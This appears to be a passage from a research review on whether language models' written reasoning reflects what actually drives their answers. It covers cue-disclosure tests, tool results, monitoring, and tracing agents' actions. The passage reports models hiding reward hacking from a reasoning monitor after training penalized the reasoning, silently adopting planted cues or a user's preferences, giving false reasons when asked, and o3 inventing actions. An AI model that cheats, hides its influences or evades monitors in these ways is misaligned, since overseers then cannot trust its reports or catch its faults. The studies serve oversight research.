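Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told the models that the structure might have changed and to treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen-3 8B, the share of answers that matched both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edited structure raised this share to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share at about 30%, so the model became much more accurate without its answers depending more on its written reasoning.

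### Giving the last step to a tool

A model might fail the test because it can't calculate the answer from the structure. To remove this problem, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule. On RiceChem, for example, the model passed its list of true and false marks to the tool, which returned the grade. The tool's result counted as the model's answer.

With the tool, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The main exceptions were Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, two small models whose gaps on RiceChem were 26 and 18 points. On AVeriTeC, the gap was at most 3 points for every model. How much the gap shrank is less certain, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's gap without the tool as 41 points in one place and 63 in another.

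The tool could have this effect for two reasons. It does the calculation, so a model that can't add up a checklist no longer gets the grade wrong. It also stops the model from bypassing the trace and answering from the original input. Somov and colleagues attribute most of the gap to difficulty with the calculation, but they think the larger models' failures on CRUXEval came from bypassing the trace. Bypassing may also explain much of the gap on AVeriTeC, where the models seemed unlikely to change a verdict once they had reached it.

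With the tool, a model only has to copy the edited structure into the request to pass the test. The small gap shows that the final answer follows the structure, which the software guarantees whenever the model copies correctly. But the experiment doesn't show why the model wrote that structure. It might have decided from memory that a claim was false and then answered the yes/no questions to fit. The tool would return "Refuted", and the model would still pass because flipping the answers would change the verdict. To test for this, researchers would have to change something earlier, such as the evidence, and see whether the model's answers to the questions changed.

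The tool also did not make the answers more accurate overall. When models wrote the structure and used the tool to calculate the answer, instead of calculating it themselves, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. On RiceChem, it rose from 28% to 29%. Even a tool that applies the rule perfectly will give a wrong answer if the structure is wrong, while a model working from the original input can sometimes avoid the mistake. Invalid tool calls may also account for some of the drop.

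The checklist itself lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC. The 11 models tested both ways averaged 82% when they gave a verdict directly and about 61% when they filled in a checklist first. A checklist and a tool can still make it easier to see where a verdict came from.

The experiments used open models, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. The results may therefore not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering. The models also received the evidence in the prompt, so the tests don't cover errors in choosing what to search for.

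### Checking the reasoning before acting

*Verify Before You Commit* takes a different approach, which is to check the reasoning against the evidence and repair it before the agent acts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step unfaithful if the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence don't adequately support it. Their method, SAVER, works as follows:

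1. The model writes four candidate answers with reasoning, using instructions that encourage different styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence.
2. The software selects two candidates that reason in different ways.
3. The model audits each step for six kinds of problem, including missing assumptions, contradictions and circular reasoning.
4. It repairs only the steps with problems and audits them again, for up to ten rounds.
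5. The agent then acts on the better candidate.

In one case, the question was about an arena's seating capacity. One candidate estimated 3,500 to 4,000 seats and settled on 3,700 without a source. The audit flagged the number as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced it with the exact figure from a retrieved page. This could prevent a factual error if the page is right.

With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the method greatly reduced unsupported reasoning but had little effect on accuracy compared with the best alternatives.

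| Method | Exact match | Unsupported steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 38.3% | 27.4% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 23.9% |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0% | 37.6% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 9.1% |

With repair, the share of unsupported steps was about three quarters lower, while accuracy was 0.3 points lower. The pattern was similar on another set of multi-step questions. The reduction in unsupported steps may look larger than it is, because Yuan and colleagues used the same audit procedure to repair the reasoning and to score it. If the audit misses a kind of error, the repair will leave it in place and the score won't count it.

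The audit checks whether the steps in a trace are supported, not whether they caused the answer, so a well-supported trace would pass even if the model had answered from memory. An unsupported step can also be a truthful account of how the model reached its answer. In another of the paper's examples, an agent correctly identifies the book series *Animorphs* after writing that a phrase in the question reminds it of one of the books. The audit counts this as a flaw because the agent never verified the connection, but the association may have produced the answer.

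Comparing each answer before and after its reasoning was repaired could test whether the reasoning affected the answer. The nearly constant accuracy suggests that many of the repaired steps did not determine the answers, but changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. If repair corrected 50 answers out of 1,000 and made 53 others wrong, accuracy would also fall by 0.3 points, even though the reasoning had affected more than 100 answers.

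## Whether the written reasoning reports what influenced the answer

Editing a model's reasoning can show whether the written steps affect the answer, but it can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. To find such omissions, researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue when it changes the answer. Models often leave the cue out, particularly when it comes from a tool. They leave it out less often when they need written reasoning to use it, but many factual questions don't require written reasoning.

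### Scoring a disclosure test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions, some on general academic subjects and some on graduate-level science. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. Count the cue as an influence only if the answer changes to that option.
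4. For the influenced answers, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The disclosure rate is

disclosure rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all influenced answers).

Suppose a researcher asks a model who directed *The Great Silence*, with the options (A) Sergio Corbucci, (B) Sergio Leone, (C) Sergio Sollima and (D) Enzo Castellari. Without a cue, the model correctly answers A. The researcher then adds that a Stanford professor of film believes the answer is B.

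| Answer with the cue | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Excluded, because the answer didn't change |
| C | Any | Excluded, because the cue pointed to B |
| B | The professor is an expert and says B, so B is probably right. | Disclosed |
| B | Leone made famous Italian westerns, so B is probably right. | Not disclosed |

If the cue changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 21 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 70%. The rate excludes the 70 answers that the cue didn't change.

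The excluded answers are often the majority. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases. Many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either, but this omission is harder to interpret because the cue may have had no effect.

### Results from 2023 to early 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. As Young describes it, they added biases to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the right answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. The biases changed the models' answers but weren't mentioned in the written explanations.

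"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Disclosure rose modestly, then leveled off, during reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit the cues for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

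Young used the same six kinds of cue but found much higher rates of acknowledgment. The rate averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relationship to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's cues were more explicit, the grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the tests.

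The results depend heavily on the grader. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The second method accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to the first position and rarely changed a model's choice.

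| Cue | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

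Models almost always disclosed the professor's opinion when measured by the second method, but they openly relied on it in only about half of the cases when measured by the first. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for B on other grounds, without giving the opinion as a reason.

The low disclosure rate for the supposed earlier answer is also less certain than it looks, because that cue changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for unauthorized access. An answer that switches to the planted option by chance counts as an undisclosed influence, and these chance switches make up a larger share of the changed answers when few answers change.

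All of these cues pointed to wrong answers, whereas a search result usually helps. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for search, a model's written reasoning might rarely mention a page that led it to the right answer.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether disclosure depends on where a cue appears. They gave 15 open models (4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters) cues about the user's preferences, such as political leaning or level of expertise. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result. The text was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material, such as emails,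 from which the model had to infer it.

Their standard is stricter than a mention. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. With *f* as the share of answers that follow the preference and *d* as the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision,

silent adoption = *f* × (1 − *d*).

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those answers, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The researchers used only questions on which the same model took no firm position without a cue, to avoid counting opinions it already held.

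In one case, a user in Greene County, Ohio, wanted to speak at a public meeting about a federal grant to resettle 200 Afghan refugees. The user asked GPT-OSS-120B which arguments to mention but didn't say which side to argue. A tool returned some of the user's past messages, including one about volunteering with refugees and another about refugees in Cleveland who had started businesses. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should be balanced, and it listed Cleveland as a source of evidence without mentioning the messages. It then wrote a one-sided case for accepting the grant, including a speech that urged the board to vote yes.

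All 15 models stated their decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, but OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so its large gap produced few silent adoptions. Across models, silent adoption was 3 to 21 points more common with tool results than with user messages. Fourteen of the 15 models still had a detectable gap when the cue was in the user's message but formatted like retrieved data, so formatting doesn't seem to explain the difference.

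Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message became more common, which is not much of an improvement. More reasoning effort reduced silent adoption in both GPT-OSS models but had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers also tested whether reading the reasoning helps an automated monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect that an answer followed a preference. They scored the monitor by how often it ranked an answer that followed the preference above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. For cues in the user's message, this was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than when it saw just the conversation and the answer. For cues from tools, it was not detectably higher.

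These rates probably don't carry over directly to factual search. The user in Greene County hadn't asked for a tailored answer, whereas a model that searches for a birth year is supposed to use the result, and search trajectories often contain thoughts such as "the page gives 1926". Gema and colleagues also wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models hadn't chosen to look anything up. But the experiment shows that a tool's result can shape an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In a factual search, the slant of a page or its position in the results could also influence the answer without being mentioned.

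### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Tests with planted cues may underestimate how often written reasoning reports what influenced the answer, because the cues are so easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is B" can answer B without any intermediate steps. In August 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder cases by giving models questions that they could answer only by using clues. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

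For example, a clue might say that the number of the correct option is the remainder when 7,316 × 4,829 is divided by 5. A model that can't do this calculation without writing out some of the steps will reveal the clue in those steps. Gema and colleagues note that tailoring an answer in their own test may take little reasoning, so a model can do it without working through it in the trace, and the trace need not mention it.

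METR also caught models cheating in its own evaluations by using simple monitoring of their written reasoning, so traces can be useful even if they are incomplete. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* likewise accepts that written reasoning isn't always faithful, but objects that people sometimes distrust it in general for this reason. In the example about *The Great Silence*, the model may have considered both Leone's westerns and the professor's opinion. A trace that mentioned only Leone would then be incomplete, but it could still describe part of how the model reached its answer.

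However, METR's result concerns clues that required written reasoning, and a monitor can detect a clue from scattered evidence even if the model never states that it used it. The result therefore does not establish that traces are faithful.

How far the argument applies to factual search depends on the question. To name the director of *The Great Silence*, a model only has to copy the name from a page or remember it. Neither requires written reasoning, so METR's result doesn't guarantee that the trace will show which one the model did. To work out which of six countries had the largest percentage rise in rice production, a model needs twelve figures and six calculations. It would be more likely to write these down, and a reader could then check them against the pages.

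When a model searches for a director's name and then for that director's birth year, its second query shows which name it used, even if its written reasoning doesn't. But the query doesn't show whether the name came from the first search or from memory.

A model's reason for choosing between conflicting sources is harder to check. Deciding whether to trust a thesis's title page or Microsoft's catalog entry, for example, takes one short step. A model might choose the title page because it appeared first, then write that title pages are more authoritative. The answer would be right and the explanation sensible, but the explanation would not be the reason for the choice. METR's argument gives the least reason to trust the written reasoning in such cases, even though trusting the wrong source is a major cause of errors after a search.

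Models released in 2026 also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so fewer tasks require them to reason in writing.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a model less open about what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

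Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that only counted words related to hacking would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

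In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer trying to reduce hallucinations could make the same mistake. Suppose training penalizes every thought that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. A model that used to write "I think I remember that Leone directed this" might learn to search before answering, or it might learn to omit that sentence and still answer "Leone". Either change would improve a score based on unsupported thoughts, but the second would leave the wrong answer in place and remove the warning that it came from memory.

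### Tool logs, thoughts and final accounts

When a model uses search to answer a question, the process can leave three records. The software that carries out the model's requests writes a tool log. The model writes its reasoning before and between those requests, and its final answer may also describe its work to the user.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
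| Tool log | Which requests ran, in what order, and what text they returned | Whether the returned text affected the answer |
| Thoughts | What the model wrote before it answered, including any intermediate results | Whether those thoughts produced the answer, or whether anything is missing |
| Final account | What the model told the user about its sources and actions | Whether the model took those actions or used those sources |

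Suppose a user asks when Sergio Corbucci was born, and the log shows that the model opened a biography containing the year 1926 and then answered "1926". This proves that the model received the page's text before answering, but not that the page determined the answer, because the model may have already known the year.

A researcher could test whether the year on the page influenced the answer by changing the year and checking whether the answer changes too. The original log would look the same whether or not the year had any influence.

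*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on recording what agents do, distinguishes between what happened, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. An outdated biography that gives the wrong year might influence the answer without justifying it, but the correct biography supports the answer "1926" even if the model never opened it.

A log of a model's actions is more useful for disproving the model's account of what it did than for explaining its answer. If a model writes that it checked the biography but a complete log contains no request for the page, the account is false. The same check could expose invented actions like those OpenAI and Transluce found in o3. But the log has to be reliable, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to protect their records against tampering.

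ReAct's claim to interpretability combines two of these records, because software recorded the observations but the model wrote the thoughts.

Final answers often leave out influences that appear in the reasoning traces. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgment of the planted cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so some answers may have left out the cue only because they were short. Even so, a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

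Asking a model afterward to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open models requests such as naming the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein, and either a hostile or a plausible reason for doing so. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

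| Model | Still included the item, hostile / plausible reason | Gave the inserted reason when asked, hostile / plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The models often gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, instead of the inserted one. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 edited responses, which would include those that still named the item and so had no omission to explain. If none of those responses counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate among answers that omitted the item would be about 63% for plausible reasons but only about 7% for hostile ones.
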